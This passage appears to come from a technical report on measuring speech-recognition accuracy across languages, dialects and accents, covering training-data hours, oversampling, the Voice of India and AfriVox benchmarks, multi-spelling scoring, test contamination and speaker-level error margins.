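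This evidence against the line is weaker than it looks. To remove bad subtitles, Picheny discarded every video on which the recogniser's WER exceeded 50%, but this would also have removed videos with good subtitles that the recogniser transcribed badly. The Hebrew test had less than an hour of speech. The Spanish, Russian and Japanese videos came from an older, more carefully chosen collection that Picheny thinks may be more difficult.

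### What fewer hours do to each choice of token

In *Beyond WER*, Liang, Ballier and colleagues (2025) studied how Whisper chooses tokens in 20 languages, from Basque, with 21 hours of training data, to German, with 13,344. They used about ten minutes of speech per language. At each step, Whisper assigns a probability to every token that could come next. They recorded the 50 most likely tokens and checked where the correct one ranked.

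In languages with more training hours, the correct token tended to rank higher, and Whisper gave more probability to the token it chose. It was also less uncertain overall. The researchers measured uncertainty as entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of candidate *i*. Entropy is 0 when one candidate has all the probability, 1 when two are equally likely, and 5.6 when all 50 are. The result on confidence supports the previous section's suspicion that confidence filters remove more speech in languages with little data.

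Ranking the correct tokens highly doesn't guarantee an accurate transcript. Whisper ranked them unusually high in Estonian and Azerbaijani, given the hours of training data for each, yet these languages didn't have the lowest WERs, perhaps because one wrong token can cause errors in the rest of the transcript. In a Turkish example, Whisper wrote "Selamun Aleykum" (peace be upon you) where the correct transcript began with "Silahlar" (weapons).

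Liang and colleagues also argue that Whisper defaults to generic behaviour when it lacks training data. Their evidence is that Welsh, Lithuanian, Latvian and Basque, which they call unrelated, had similar patterns of candidate tokens. This argument is less convincing, because Lithuanian and Latvian are closely related and the same analysis describes Basque as an outlier.

The study covers only languages written in the Latin alphabet, so it can't show whether tokens explain the results for Hebrew and Korean. In trial runs with other scripts, Whisper often transcribed the speech in Latin letters. The study also excludes languages with a WER above 60%, where the effects of scarce data are probably greatest.

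### A newer model with 1,600 languages

The hours above are for Whisper's 2022 training data. Later versions were trained on about 5 million hours, and newer systems are trained in other ways, so the old line may no longer predict accuracy. Meta's Omnilingual ASR, for example, was trained on far more untranscribed than transcribed speech. Keren and colleagues sorted its languages by transcribed hours and counted a language as meeting their quality threshold if the system made fewer than one error per ten characters (a CER below 10%).

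| Transcribed hours | Languages | Average CER | Languages with CER below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 546 | 18.0% | 195 (36%) |
| 10 to 50 | 881 | under 5% | 841 (95%) |
| Over 50 | 249 | 3.1% | 236 (95%) |

The results improve sharply at around ten hours and hardly change after that. Whisper was trained on 47 hours of Azerbaijani and still got nearly a quarter of the words wrong. The large amount of untranscribed speech probably explains much of the difference, because a model that has already learned the sounds of languages needs fewer transcripts to learn to transcribe one.

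The threshold is quite lenient. If errors fell at random, a CER of 10% would mean at least one error in 41% of five-letter words. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but speakers of a language that passes could still get transcripts that need a lot of correction.

The groups also differ in what the model had to transcribe. MMS-lab, an earlier Meta collection, has clean, mostly religious recordings in over 1,000 languages, with a handful of speakers per language. The Omnilingual ASR Corpus, in which people talk freely, averages 9.6 training hours per language, so many of its languages probably fall into the lowest group. A smaller version of the model had a CER of 6.1% on MMS-lab and 26.1% on the newer corpus. Some of the apparent effect of having fewer than ten hours must therefore come from harder test recordings, and Keren and colleagues warn against comparing error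 rates across collections.

The type of test may also explain why the average CER was 2.0% for 83 languages of the Amazon basin but 9.1% for 209 Indo-European languages, a family that includes English and Hindi. Whisper's results would suggest the opposite. Easier Amazonian tests seem a more likely explanation than the model having learned those languages better.

### Giving small languages a larger share of training

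Like OmniVoice's developers, Keren and colleagues over-sampled small languages, which means that they used those recordings more often. They set the probability of drawing language *l* by

$$p_l \propto \left(\frac{n_l}{N}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $n_l$ is the language's hours, *N* is the total and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\beta = 1$, each language gets a share equal to its share of the hours. At $\beta = 0$, all languages get equal shares.

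Suppose a collection has 1,000 hours of one language and 10 of another. The small language gets 1% of the training at $\beta = 1$, 9% at 0.5, 24% at 0.25 and 50% at 0. In the last case, the model goes through the 10 hours a hundred times for each pass through the 1,000. (The repetition rule for OmniVoice in the previous section is nearly equivalent to $\beta = 0.8$, which would give the small language 2.5%.)

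The Meta team used the formula twice, once to balance languages within each collection and once to balance the collections. They trained a smaller model with seven combinations of the two settings. These are the average CERs for three of them:

| Setting | Over 50 hours | 10 to 50 hours | Under 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No over-sampling | 6.8% | 8.1% | 26.4% |
| Moderate (0.5 for collections, 0.25 for languages) | 6.5% | 7.9% | 23.1% |
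| Equal shares | 6.3% | 6.1% | 21.1% |

Equal shares worked best for all three groups, even the languages with the most data. But the team chose the moderate setting for its final models, because equal shares made the model spend too much of its training on clean MMS-lab recordings. Compared with the moderate setting, equal shares raised the CER from 16.4% to 17.7% on Common Voice and from 25.4% to 27.6% on Babel, which has noisier audio. On the eight languages of Multilingual LibriSpeech, a set of audiobooks, the CER rose from 3.2% without over-sampling to 3.9% with equal shares. Small languages can therefore take training away from large ones, even though an average over 249 large languages doesn't show the effect.

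Moderate over-sampling cut the character error rate (CER) of the languages with the least training data by more than three points without any new recordings. Two models trained on the same data can therefore differ noticeably in accuracy, so a developer who publishes the hours of training data should also publish the sampling setting.

### Languages with no training data

The formula can't forecast accuracy for a language with zero hours of training data, because it would divide by zero. But models can transcribe a new language to some extent if they were trained on similar ones. Keren and colleagues removed 32 languages from the transcribed training data and tested two kinds of recogniser on them. Without examples of the new language to imitate, the recognisers had average CERs of 26.3% and 31.0%.

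German was one of the 32. For "was kommt als nächstes" (what comes next), one model wrote "vas komt als nekstes", which represents the sounds correctly but doesn't follow German spelling. The CER is 26% and the WER is 75%, so a reader could understand the transcript, but a search for any word except "als" would fail. The encoder's untranscribed training speech may well have included German. Accuracy would probably be lower for a language missing from that data too.

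Rouditchenko and colleagues asked which kinds of training data help most with a new language. They compared Whisper with XLS-R, a Meta model trained on 436,000 hours of untranscribed speech. Both models had been trained on roughly 100 languages or more, but on none of the 13 that the researchers chose. Without further training, Whisper's transcripts in these languages were incomprehensible, so the researchers fine-tuned both models (trained them further) on a small set of recordings in each language.

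After that, XLS-R had an average CER of 10.5% on the 13 new languages and the medium-sized Whisper had 12.6%, although Whisper is more than twice as large. On 18 languages that both models had already been trained on, Whisper did better, at 7.7% against 9.3%. The likely reason is how much training data each model had from related languages. Eight of the 13 new languages, including Xhosa, Igbo and Wolof, belong to the Atlantic-Congo family. XLS-R had about 1,500 hours from that family and Whisper had 5.4. Whisper did better on only two new languages, Asturian and Kabuverdianu (the creole of Cape Verde). The researchers class both as Indo-European, the family in which Whisper had more data.

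An inventory can therefore be useful even for a language missing from the training data, if it also totals the hours by language family. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of related languages, because the two models were also trained by different methods. XLS-R still did better on Sorani Kurdish, even though that language is Indo-European. It also did better on Luo, although neither model's training data included Luo's family. Rouditchenko and colleagues attribute this to the family's similarity to Atlantic-Congo, an explanation that makes the theory that related languages help hard to disprove.

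Some skills transfer between languages more easily than spelling. In *Where Words Begin and End*, Zolkepli (2026) fine-tuned Whisper to mark when each word in a known transcript starts and stops. The training data was 47 hours of speech in 87 languages, with word boundaries that people had placed or corrected by hand. A version trained only on English gained most of the same skill. The task doesn't require the ability to write a language, because the model is given the transcript. The count of 87 languages also overstates the data's breadth. Korean accounts for 27 of the hours, English for about 14 and Dutch for 5, while single words from dozens of other languages make up less than one hour.

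### What adding hours would do

The line compares different languages, so it may not predict how much one language would gain from more data. Languages with more hours tend to have other advantages too. They may have better transcripts, a more settled spelling, more relatives in the data and tokens that suit their words. For Estonian, adding 615 hours to Whisper's 41 would give 656, sixteen times as much, and the line would then predict a WER of 11% instead of 22%. But recording more Estonian would not provide any of those other advantages.

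Radford and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of more data when they trained a medium-sized Whisper on samples of the full dataset.

| Hours in total | Average WER, many languages | Average WER, English tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 92.4% | 30.5% |
| 13,621 | 56.6% | 14.4% |
| 54,486 | 36.4% | 10.9% |
| 681,070 | 29.2% | 9.9% |

From the first row to the third, the data grew 16-fold and the average WER across languages fell by 61%, which is more than the line predicts. The last step multiplied the data by 12.5, but the WER only fell to 29.2%, while the line predicts 19.4%. Radford and colleagues suggest that the model may have been too small or trained too briefly to make use of the full dataset, or that adding more data may bring little further improvement. Either way, the benefit of an extra hour depends on how much data a model already has. The experiment also increased the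 data for all languages together, so it doesn't show what would happen if only the Estonian data grew.

Rouditchenko and colleagues' results on known languages avoid part of the problem because they compare two models on the same language, so spelling, script and grammar are the same for both. Whisper had 260 times as much Mandarin as XLS-R, and its medium-sized version had a CER of 7.8%, against 20.3% for XLS-R. For Khmer, XLS-R had 33 hours and Whisper had 1.3, and the error rates were 12.5% for XLS-R and 18.6% for Whisper. Across the 18 languages, the model with more hours tended to have fewer errors, though the researchers estimated that XLS-R needed about nine times the hours to have fewer errors than the larger Whisper. This is better evidence that hours matter than the line is. A stricter test would be to retrain one model with part of its data missing, which Keren and colleagues also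 did.

### Accents within a language's total

Whisper's line has only one point for English, so it can't show whether some accents do worse than others. Radford and colleagues report that the best Whisper had a WER of 7.0% on English speech from the European Parliament, but 18.6% on a separate set of accented English. The smallest Whisper, with one fortieth of the parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training), had 11.6% and 18.8% on the same two sets. Making the model larger therefore reduced errors on the parliamentary speech but barely changed them on the accented set.

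Training on 438,000 hours of English did not guarantee a low error rate on every set of English speech. But the high error rates don't prove that the accents were missing from the training data. The two sets may differ in more than accent, and errors in the reference transcripts could explain why models of such different sizes all do about equally badly.

Knowing how many hours of training data each accent has would not be enough to predict its accuracy with the formula. Suppose 1% of Whisper's English training data, about 4,400 hours, were in one accent. The forecast WER would be 7.1% if the accent counted as a separate language, but 2.2% if every hour of English helped equally. The right figure depends on how much the model learns about one accent from the others, which a comparison between languages doesn't measure.

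## Building and scoring a test for varieties that nobody listed

When an inventory can't predict how well a model handles a variety, someone has to record people who speak it and compare the model's transcripts with what they said. *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) describes a large, well-documented test from India, with 536 hours of phone conversation from 36,691 speakers of 15 languages. The team came from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras and Josh Talks, an online platform with millions of users in India.

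### Choosing varieties and finding speakers

A census or dialect survey is a better starting point than a developer's list of supported languages, which omits the varieties one is looking for. Voice of India includes Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi, which India's 2011 census classes under Hindi and for which many speech recognisers have no setting. The researchers grouped districts with similar dialects into 139 regional clusters and allocated recordings to the clusters in proportion to their populations.

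Proportional sampling works well for estimating a national average, but it includes few speakers from small groups. If 2% of the population speaks a variety, a proportional test of 1,000 people includes only 20 of its speakers. The test could instead recruit 100 of them and still give the variety a 2% weight in the overall average.

Josh Talks recruited speakers through its own community, checked that they knew the language, and paid those it accepted. Many used cheap phones on weak connections, as many real users do. Recruiting online still misses people who are rarely online, and those people may well have the strongest regional speech.

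Voice of India also used two of the cleaning steps that can distort training data. Language identification software removed recordings that seemed to be in the wrong language, and DNSMOS removed those with poor predicted sound quality. One of the language identifiers came from Meta's MMS project, whose identifiers often mislabel accented English. If the software made similar mistakes here, it removed some of the speech that was most important to include in the test. As with training data, people who speak the variety should check a sample of the rejected recordings.

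### Read or spontaneous speech

If all speakers read the same sentences, score differences between groups can't come from what they chose to say. But people reading standard sentences use standard words and grammar, so the test measures accent but not dialect. Reading is also impractical for a variety that its speakers seldom write.

Voice of India uses phone conversations in which two people discuss an assigned topic, such as travel or education, with follow-up questions to keep them talking. The researchers favored clips with rare words when selecting from the recordings. This tests a wider vocabulary but probably raises error rates above those for everyday talk.

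The choice between read speech and conversation can matter more than any difference between groups of speakers. In *Vimarsha*, Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested recognisers on 22 Indian languages. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a WER of 22% on read speech and nearly 39% on conversation. Only the conversations came over a phone line, so sound quality may explain part of the difference. A test that compares groups should use the same mix of reading and conversation for each.

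### Writing the reference transcripts

Human transcribers often start from a machine-made draft because correcting is faster than typing. They may leave the draft unchanged wherever it looks acceptable, which favours the system that produced it.

For Voice of India, fine-tuned versions of Whisper drafted the transcripts in 11 languages. IndicConformer, an open recogniser from the IIT Madras group AI4Bharat, drafted them in Assamese, Odia, Urdu and Maithili. A native speaker then checked each draft against the audio, and others cross-checked it in six rounds.

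IndicConformer was also one of the systems under test. It ranks first or second in the four languages for which it wrote the drafts, and between fourth and eighth in the other 11. Some strong competitors don't support Assamese, Urdu or Maithili, which explains part of this. But the pattern is still suspicious enough that testers building a new test should draft the transcripts with a system they won't score. Alternatively, they could have people write a few hundred transcripts from scratch and check whether the ranking changes on those.

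### Scoring against several accepted spellings

Ordinary WER is unfair to varieties without settled spelling, such as Luxembourgish, because it counts any spelling other than the transcriber's as an error.

To measure the problem, Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026) asked experienced transcribers to correct a recogniser's output in 22 languages for *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*. They then compared the corrected versions with the original human transcripts of the same recordings. The two differed by 20.4% WER on average, so a model that matched one perfectly would appear to get about a fifth of the words wrong when scored against the other. Spelling accounts for only some of the difference, because transcribers also made mistakes and some audio was ambiguous.

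Their remedy is a list of accepted spellings for each word or phrase. The scoring software chooses whichever combination of spellings is closest to the model's output, then counts errors as usual. If *h* is the model's transcript, and *r* is a reference made by picking one entry from each list $G_1, \dots, G_N$, the orthographically informed word error rate (OIWER) is

$$\text{OIWER} = \min_{r \in G_1 \times \cdots \times G_N} \frac{S(r,h) + D(r,h) + I(r,h)}{|r|}$$

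where *S*, *D* and *I* count errors as in ordinary WER and |*r*| is the number of words in the chosen reference.

An English example comes from Josh Talks' *How well does ElevenLabs Scribe v2 understand Indian Speech?* (2026). The reference transcript is "Please organise the travelling itinerary and email the programme to my favourite colleague". The model recognised every word but used American spellings and a hyphen.

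| Reference | organise | travelling | email | programme | favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | organize | traveling | e-mail | program | favorite |
| One spelling | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Several spellings | right | right | right | right | right |

The model has five errors in 13 words (a WER of 38%) against the single reference and none with the lists. If it had also written "college" for "colleague", its WER would be 46% against the single reference and 8% with the lists, so a real mistake still counts as an error.

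Lists can cover phrases as well as words, which lets "five six eight four nine" match "56849". In Hindi they often include forms in both Latin letters and Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. In one clip, the borrowed English word "use" has three accepted forms, one in Latin letters and two in Devanagari. Voice of India also makes half-finished words optional, so a model isn't penalized for leaving them out.

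Accepting several spellings affects some languages much more than others. Averaged over the recognisers that Bhogale, Javed and colleagues tested, it lowered the error rate by 14.4 points in Tamil and 13.9 in Malayalam, but by only 5.3 in Marathi. For one recogniser, a fine-tuned version of Nvidia's Canary, the error rate was 13.8 points higher in Tamil than in Hindi under ordinary WER and 8.3 points higher under OIWER, so about 40% of the apparent gap came from the scoring method.

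### When a language model writes the spellings

Listing spellings by hand is slow. Even checking a machine-made list took Bhogale, Javed and colleagues' transcribers 1.2 minutes per clip, and at that rate checking all 306,230 clips in Voice of India would take about 6,100 hours. Language models can draft the lists quickly, but they can add invented spellings or different words, which hides real errors, or leave out valid spellings, which penalises correct transcripts. Omissions seem most likely for varieties that rarely appear in writing in the model's training data.

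Some evidence suggests that the machine-made lists are good enough. Bhogale, Javed and colleagues scored 40,300 clips twice, once with lists that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written and once with the same lists after people had corrected them. The two sets of scores had a squared correlation of 0.89. But this figure pools 22 languages, so it could hide poor lists in a few of them. The correlation could also be high if the uncorrected lists were consistently too generous.

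For Voice of India, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the lists from the human transcript and all the recognisers' outputs. The researchers then asked the same model to remove invalid entries. People reviewed some cases in which at least four of the eight best systems agreed on wording missing from the list. Josh Talks' *Building Voice of India* (2026) gives a different account, in which native-speaking linguists build the lists and reviewers approve them.

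Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro were among the systems scored. Writing the answer key gave neither model an obvious overall lead, since Sarvam Audio, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, had the lowest or joint lowest error rate in 12 of the 15 languages. However, Gemini 3 Pro came first in Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi, where spelling is probably less settled than in Hindi. It may simply be better at these two languages, but the published scores don't rule out that writing the answer key helped.

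*Vimarsha* takes its candidate spellings from several recognisers' outputs, because a language model might invent forms that nobody uses. Then 133 annotators removed wrong entries and added missing ones. A smaller project can reasonably compromise by drafting the lists with a language model that isn't under test, then having speakers of each variety check a random sample and count the wrong and missing entries. If either count is much higher for one variety, the comparison between varieties isn't fair yet.

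### Keeping the test out of the training data

A test no longer measures how well a model handles new speech if the model has learned from the test. This is called leakage or contamination. The risk is higher for small varieties, because a public test set may be among the few recordings that exist.

*Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) reports that the developer of one Swiss German recogniser listed a collection called All Swiss German Dialects Test Set among its training data. Another system reached a WER of 12.1% on a different test without training on any of that test's sentences. But about half of its 1,033 training hours came from the group that made the test, and those transcripts followed the same conventions as the test. The system could therefore learn how that group writes Swiss German down, which wouldn't help a user who writes it differently.

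A test's sentences can leak into training data even if its audio doesn't. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) found test sentences from LibriSpeech (a set of audiobooks) and Common Voice in text used to train language models. Recognisers built on those models gave the leaked sentences higher probabilities, but the recognisers' error rates hardly changed. Leaked text therefore seems less serious than training on the test recordings.

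The usual protection is to publish a small sample and keep the rest private, with no speaker in both parts. Voice of India keeps most of its data private, and Josh Talks runs the evaluations. Keeping data private protects the transcripts better than the audio, because testing a commercial service normally means sending it the recordings, and 11 of the 14 systems in the April paper are commercial services. A contract can forbid the company to keep the recordings, but replacing part of the test each year is safer.

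#### The private accent sets on the Open ASR Leaderboard

The Open ASR Leaderboard, run by the AI platform Hugging Face, ranks speech recognisers. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Open ASR Leaderboard* that anyone can download the test sets with a few lines of code. This makes the results easy to reproduce, but it also makes it easy for developers to train their models on the test data.

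Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes the 11 private sets of English speech added to the leaderboard in May 2026. The data suppliers Appen and DataoceanAI provided nearly 30 hours in total.

| Accent | Read | Conversation | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 3.88 | 12.11 | 15.99 |
| British | 2.43 | 5.96 | 8.39 |
| Indian | 1.02 | 1.37 | 2.39 |
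| Canadian | 1.53 | – | 1.53 |
| Australian | 1.42 | – | 1.42 |

The leaderboard publishes one average for the five American sets and another for the six non-American ones, with each set counting equally. It withholds the scores on individual sets so that developers can't tune a model to one supplier or accent, but this also means users can't see which accent a model handles badly. If a model had a WER of 5% on each of the four British, Canadian and Australian sets and 20% on each of the two Indian ones, its non-American average would be 10%, the same as for a model with 10% on all six.

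The two averages also mix reading and conversation differently: three of the five American sets are conversation, compared with two of the six non-American sets. Suppose a model had a WER of 4% on reading and 12% on conversation in every accent. Its averages would be 8.8% for American speech and 6.7% for non-American speech, so it would appear to favour non-American accents even though it treated all accents alike. Comparing reading and conversation separately would remove this problem without revealing the score for any one accent.

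Wei Chu, a researcher at Olewave, objected in a comment that both suppliers also sell training data to companies that build recognisers. Hugging Face replied that it leaves the private sets out of the default ranking. It had asked the suppliers not to give the private recordings to clients, and Appen (2026) describes the recordings as off-limits to developers. But Hugging Face accepts that similar data could still help those clients, and says that using two suppliers balances the advantage.

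The objection is serious, because the Swiss German case shows how a model can benefit from a test maker's other data. Using two suppliers gives little protection against a developer that can afford to buy from both. Still, a private test with this weakness is harder to exploit than a public one. Hugging Face could check for the problem by comparing each model's rank on the two suppliers' test sets, since a model trained on one supplier's data should do unusually well on that supplier's set. Test data from an organisation that sells no training data would be better.

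### What Voice of India found

These are the April 2026 error rates for Hindi and three related languages, with several spellings accepted. Omnilingual ASR is the Meta recogniser described earlier.

| System | Hindi | Bhojpuri | Chhattisgarhi | Maithili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Audio | 5.0% | 20.9% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0% | 18.4% | 17.2% | 25.6% |
| Amazon Transcribe | 6.8% | 36.0% | 32.9% | – |
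| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 7.7% | 23.5% | 20.3% | – |
| IndicConformer | 8.2% | 35.4% | 31.6% | 24.7% |
| Omnilingual ASR (7B) | 13.7% | 31.4% | 26.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 33.9% | 49.0% | 45.2% | 60.4% |

A system that scores well on Hindi may not score well on the other three. Amazon's system is within two points of Sarvam Audio on Hindi but 15 points behind it on Bhojpuri.

If a system had no setting for Bhojpuri or Chhattisgarhi, the researchers named the language in a prompt where they could, and otherwise set the system to Hindi. Some of these scores therefore show how well a Hindi recogniser recognises Bhojpuri, which is what a Bhojpuri speaker would experience. For Maithili, however, the researchers left the score blank if a system didn't support the language. Blanks are left out of averages, so a system can look better by not supporting a language it would handle badly. A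 test of unlisted varieties is more informative if it runs every system with the nearest available setting and marks the result as unsupported.

Errors on dialect words can reverse the meaning of a sentence. According to Josh Talks' *How Well Does Microsoft Speech-to-Text Understand Indian Speech?* (2026), Microsoft's system got the Bhojpuri negative *naikhe* wrong in 66.8% of its 232 occurrences, while the best comparison system got it wrong in 1.5%.

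In that August report, Indic-Transcribe-core, a recogniser from Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat, had error rates of 3.5% on Hindi, 13.3% on Bhojpuri, 13.6% on Chhattisgarhi and 11.3% on Maithili. Some of the apparent progress since April probably comes from changes to the test, since even IndicConformer, which dates from 2024, went from 24.7% to 15.4% on Maithili. The April and August scores are therefore not comparable.

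AI4Bharat helped to create both the Voice of India test and the leading system. There is no evidence that it trained on the private recordings, but an outside group should confirm the result. The model page for Bodhan AI's *Indic-Transcribe-core* lists an error rate of 9.3% for Gemini 3 Pro on Hindi in this test, while Josh Talks reports 4.7%. How someone runs a competitor's system can evidently affect its score as much as the difference between systems.

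#### Districts and people who have moved

The average error rate of four systems varied by district, from about 4% in Nainital, in the Himalayan foothills, to about 44% in Mannarakkat, in Kerala. Most people speak Hindi in Nainital and Malayalam in Mannarakkat, so this range reflects differences between languages as well as regions.

On Hindi, ElevenLabs Scribe v2's error rate ranged from 2.4% to 12.1% across 238 districts and was 5.8% in Gorakhpur. In its April account, Josh Talks gives Gorakhpur an average error rate of 38.5% across four systems and attributes it to poor coverage of Bhojpuri. The systems differ, but the contrast suggests that the variety someone speaks affects error rates more than the district they come from.

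Error rates were especially high for some people who had left their home region. Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu, in the far south, had rates of 55% to 65%, compared with 17% to 33% for Chhattisgarhi overall on most of the systems above. The test has only 349 Chhattisgarhi speakers, so those in Tamil Nadu are probably few, and a few bad connections could explain the high rate. The difference is still a good reason to record both where people grew up and where they live now.

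#### Gender and income

The differences by gender and income were much smaller. Error rates were 3.1 to 4.3 points lower for women than for men. Richer speakers had slightly higher error rates than poorer ones, perhaps because they mixed in more English. For Gemini 3 Pro and Sarvam Audio, error rates varied by under 2% with income.

Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues call the demographic differences small, while Josh Talks describes a "19–21% male-speaker penalty". Both can be right, because a gap of four percentage points is a fifth of a 20% error rate. Some of the gap may come from what people talked about, because the conversations were unscripted, although Josh Talks says the men and women spoke identical content.

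### Why speakers matter more than words

If a test has only ten speakers, the result depends heavily on who they are, even if they speak 100,000 words between them. One person who mumbles or has a bad phone can change the average, and recording that person for longer doesn't help.

Suppose each speaker has a personal error rate, and these rates have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. With *K* speakers who say equal numbers of words, *N* words in all and an average error rate of *p*, the standard error of the result is roughly

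$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

Adding more words shrinks only the second term, which is usually tiny already. The table uses invented values for the average error rate (20%) and the standard deviation (10 percentage points). The margin is 1.96 standard errors, which gives a 95% interval.

| Speakers | Words each | Total words | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | ±6.2 points |
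| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | ±6.2 points |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | ±2.9 points |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | ±1.6 points |

Collecting ten times as many words from the same ten people makes no visible difference to the margin of error, but spreading the same number of words across twenty times as many people cuts it by about three quarters. A calculation that treated all 10,000 words as independent would give ±0.8 points regardless of the number of speakers, which is far too narrow for ten speakers.

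Voice of India has plenty of speakers for comparing languages, but far fewer for comparing districts. Under the same assumptions, its 390 Bhojpuri speakers would give a margin of about one point. Bhojpuri has an average of 129 clips per district, more than Hindi's 72, but they come from about four speakers, compared with 14 for Hindi. Four speakers would give a margin of nearly ten points.

*Vimarsha* reports a similar problem in Kannada, a language of southern India. IndicConformer had a WER of 54.9% in the northern district of Koppal and 18.2% in Hassan, further south. Bhogale, Anand and colleagues suggest that contact with Urdu and Marathi has changed northern Kannada. The model also did badly in several neighbouring northern districts, so chance is a less likely explanation. But the Kannada recordings average only ten speakers and six minutes per district, so the exact figures are unreliable.

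#### Resampling whole speakers

In practice nobody knows $\sigma$ in advance, and some people talk far more than others. The blockwise bootstrap estimates the uncertainty directly from the test results. To compare two groups, the tester draws speakers at random from each group, with replacement, until each sample is as large as the original group. Some people appear more than once and others not at all, but all of a person's recordings stay together. The tester then computes both error rates and the gap between them, and repeats the process at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the gaps is the interval.

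Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, tested the method on simulated data with a known difference between two recognisers. They generated 3,000 utterances in blocks of 30, with strongly correlated errors within each block. Intervals meant to contain the true difference 95% of the time did so only 41% of the time when they resampled single utterances, and 96% of the time when they resampled whole blocks. On two sets of real recordings, the block intervals were about 1.5 and 2 times as wide as those from single utterances.

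In Voice of India, two people share each conversation and its topic, so it would be safer to resample conversations than individuals. Conversations that have a speaker in common should also stay together. When speakers aren't labelled, *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) shows how to infer which recordings to group before resampling. No resampling method can make up for having only a few speakers, because it reuses their recordings and adds no information about how other people speak.

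### Reporting the gap

The gap between two groups can be measured as a difference in percentage points or as a ratio, and the two measures can rank systems in opposite orders. The table compares Bhojpuri with Hindi using the April scores, and also shows the worst result among the four languages.

| System | Difference | Ratio | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.4 points | 3.1 | Maithili, 25.6% |
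| GPT-4o Transcribe | 15.1 points | 1.4 | Maithili, 60.4% |
| Sarvam Audio | 15.9 points | 4.2 | Maithili, 24.8% |
| Omnilingual ASR (7B) | 17.7 points | 2.3 | Maithili, 48.2% |
| IndicConformer | 27.2 points | 4.3 | Bhojpuri, 35.4% |

GPT-4o Transcribe is the fairest system by the ratio of Bhojpuri to Hindi error rates, but only because it handles Hindi badly too. A Bhojpuri speaker would be much better off with Sarvam Audio, even though its ratio is three times as high. A report therefore needs three measures, each with an interval: the difference in percentage points, which shows how many extra errors the disadvantaged group gets; the ratio, which shows how unequal the service is; and the worst group's error rate, which shows whether the system is usable for everyone.

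The ratio can also rise while everyone's results improve. Between April and August, IndicConformer's error rate fell from 8.2% to 6.1% on Hindi and from 35.4% to 30.1% on Bhojpuri. The difference shrank from 27.2 to 24.0 points, but the ratio grew from 4.3 to 4.9. Someone could claim that the gap had narrowed by publishing only the difference, or that it had widened by publishing only the ratio, although the recogniser itself had probably not changed.

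When a test compares many groups, the worst score needs extra care because it is partly due to bad luck. Some of the 238 Hindi districts have only 20 clips, which probably means about four speakers. If individual Hindi speakers' error rates had a standard deviation of five points, such a district could score five points above or below its true rate. Setting a minimum number of speakers before looking at the results removes the least reliable groups from the ranking. The best check on the group that still comes last is to record new speakers from it and score them separately.

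## What tests show for African languages and for accents of English

Many African languages have tens of millions of speakers but little recorded speech, so they are useful for checking how well models handle the languages they are said to support. In *AfriVox*, Awobade, Sanni and colleagues (2026) tested a dozen models on 20 languages spoken in Africa, including Swahili, Yoruba, French and Egyptian Arabic, and on English in more than 100 African accents.

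The recordings in the 20 languages total 81.5 hours and come mostly from existing collections such as FLEURS and Common Voice. The researchers also made a new collection, AfriVox-Medical. Native speakers translated written English conversations between doctors and patients, then read the translations aloud. Reviewers checked a sample of each contributor's work and kept contributors who got at least 80% right. Some faulty clips probably remain, so even a perfect model would show some errors.

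The English recordings total 63.2 hours, and two thirds of that comes from the parliaments of Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Most of the accents come from AfriSpeech-200, in which people read medical and general text aloud. It contributes 18.7 hours from 750 speakers with 108 accents, or about seven speakers and ten minutes per accent. That is too little for a reliable score on each accent, and AfriVox reports its English results by collection rather than by accent.

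Some of the models are speech recognisers, such as Whisper, Meta's MMS and Omnilingual ASR, and Nvidia's Canary and Parakeet. Others are speech-text models, such as GPT-4o and two versions of Google's Gemini (2.0 Flash and 3 Flash). The test also includes a preview of Sahara v2, a recogniser from Intron, a company that specialises in African speech.

The researchers removed accent marks before scoring. This matters most for Yoruba, where the marks show tone and vowel quality. Without them, the words for "husband", "vehicle" and "hoe" all become *oko*. The choice is reasonable because many people leave the marks out when they type, but a reader who needs them would find more errors than the scores reflect.

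### How a language came to count as covered

Awobade and colleagues used three kinds of evidence to decide which languages a model covers. For models such as Whisper and MMS, they used the developer's list of languages. They drew on earlier research, including the multilingual benchmark mSTEB. For models such as GPT-4o and Gemini, they could also write to the model in a language and check whether it replied fluently.

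A written chat can't show whether a model recognises speech, since a model can learn to write Kinyarwanda from web pages without any recordings. GPT-4o counted as covering all 20 languages, but its WER exceeded 100% in 14 of them. These failures contradict OpenAI's claims less clearly than Whisper's do, because OpenAI had not necessarily claimed that GPT-4o could transcribe those languages.

Whisper has scores for only eight of the 20 languages, because the researchers left out those that aren't on Whisper's list. An average over those eight would overstate its performance across all 20, as with the blanks in Voice of India.

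### Supported languages that failed

The table gives WERs for nine of the languages, with all the collections for each language pooled.

| Language | Whisper large-v3 | Gemini 3 Flash | Omnilingual ASR | Sahara v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 9.3% | 6.6% | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Swahili | 62.8% | 15.8% | 17.4% | 11.5% |
| Afrikaans | 45.4% | 16.5% | 21.8% | 34.6% |
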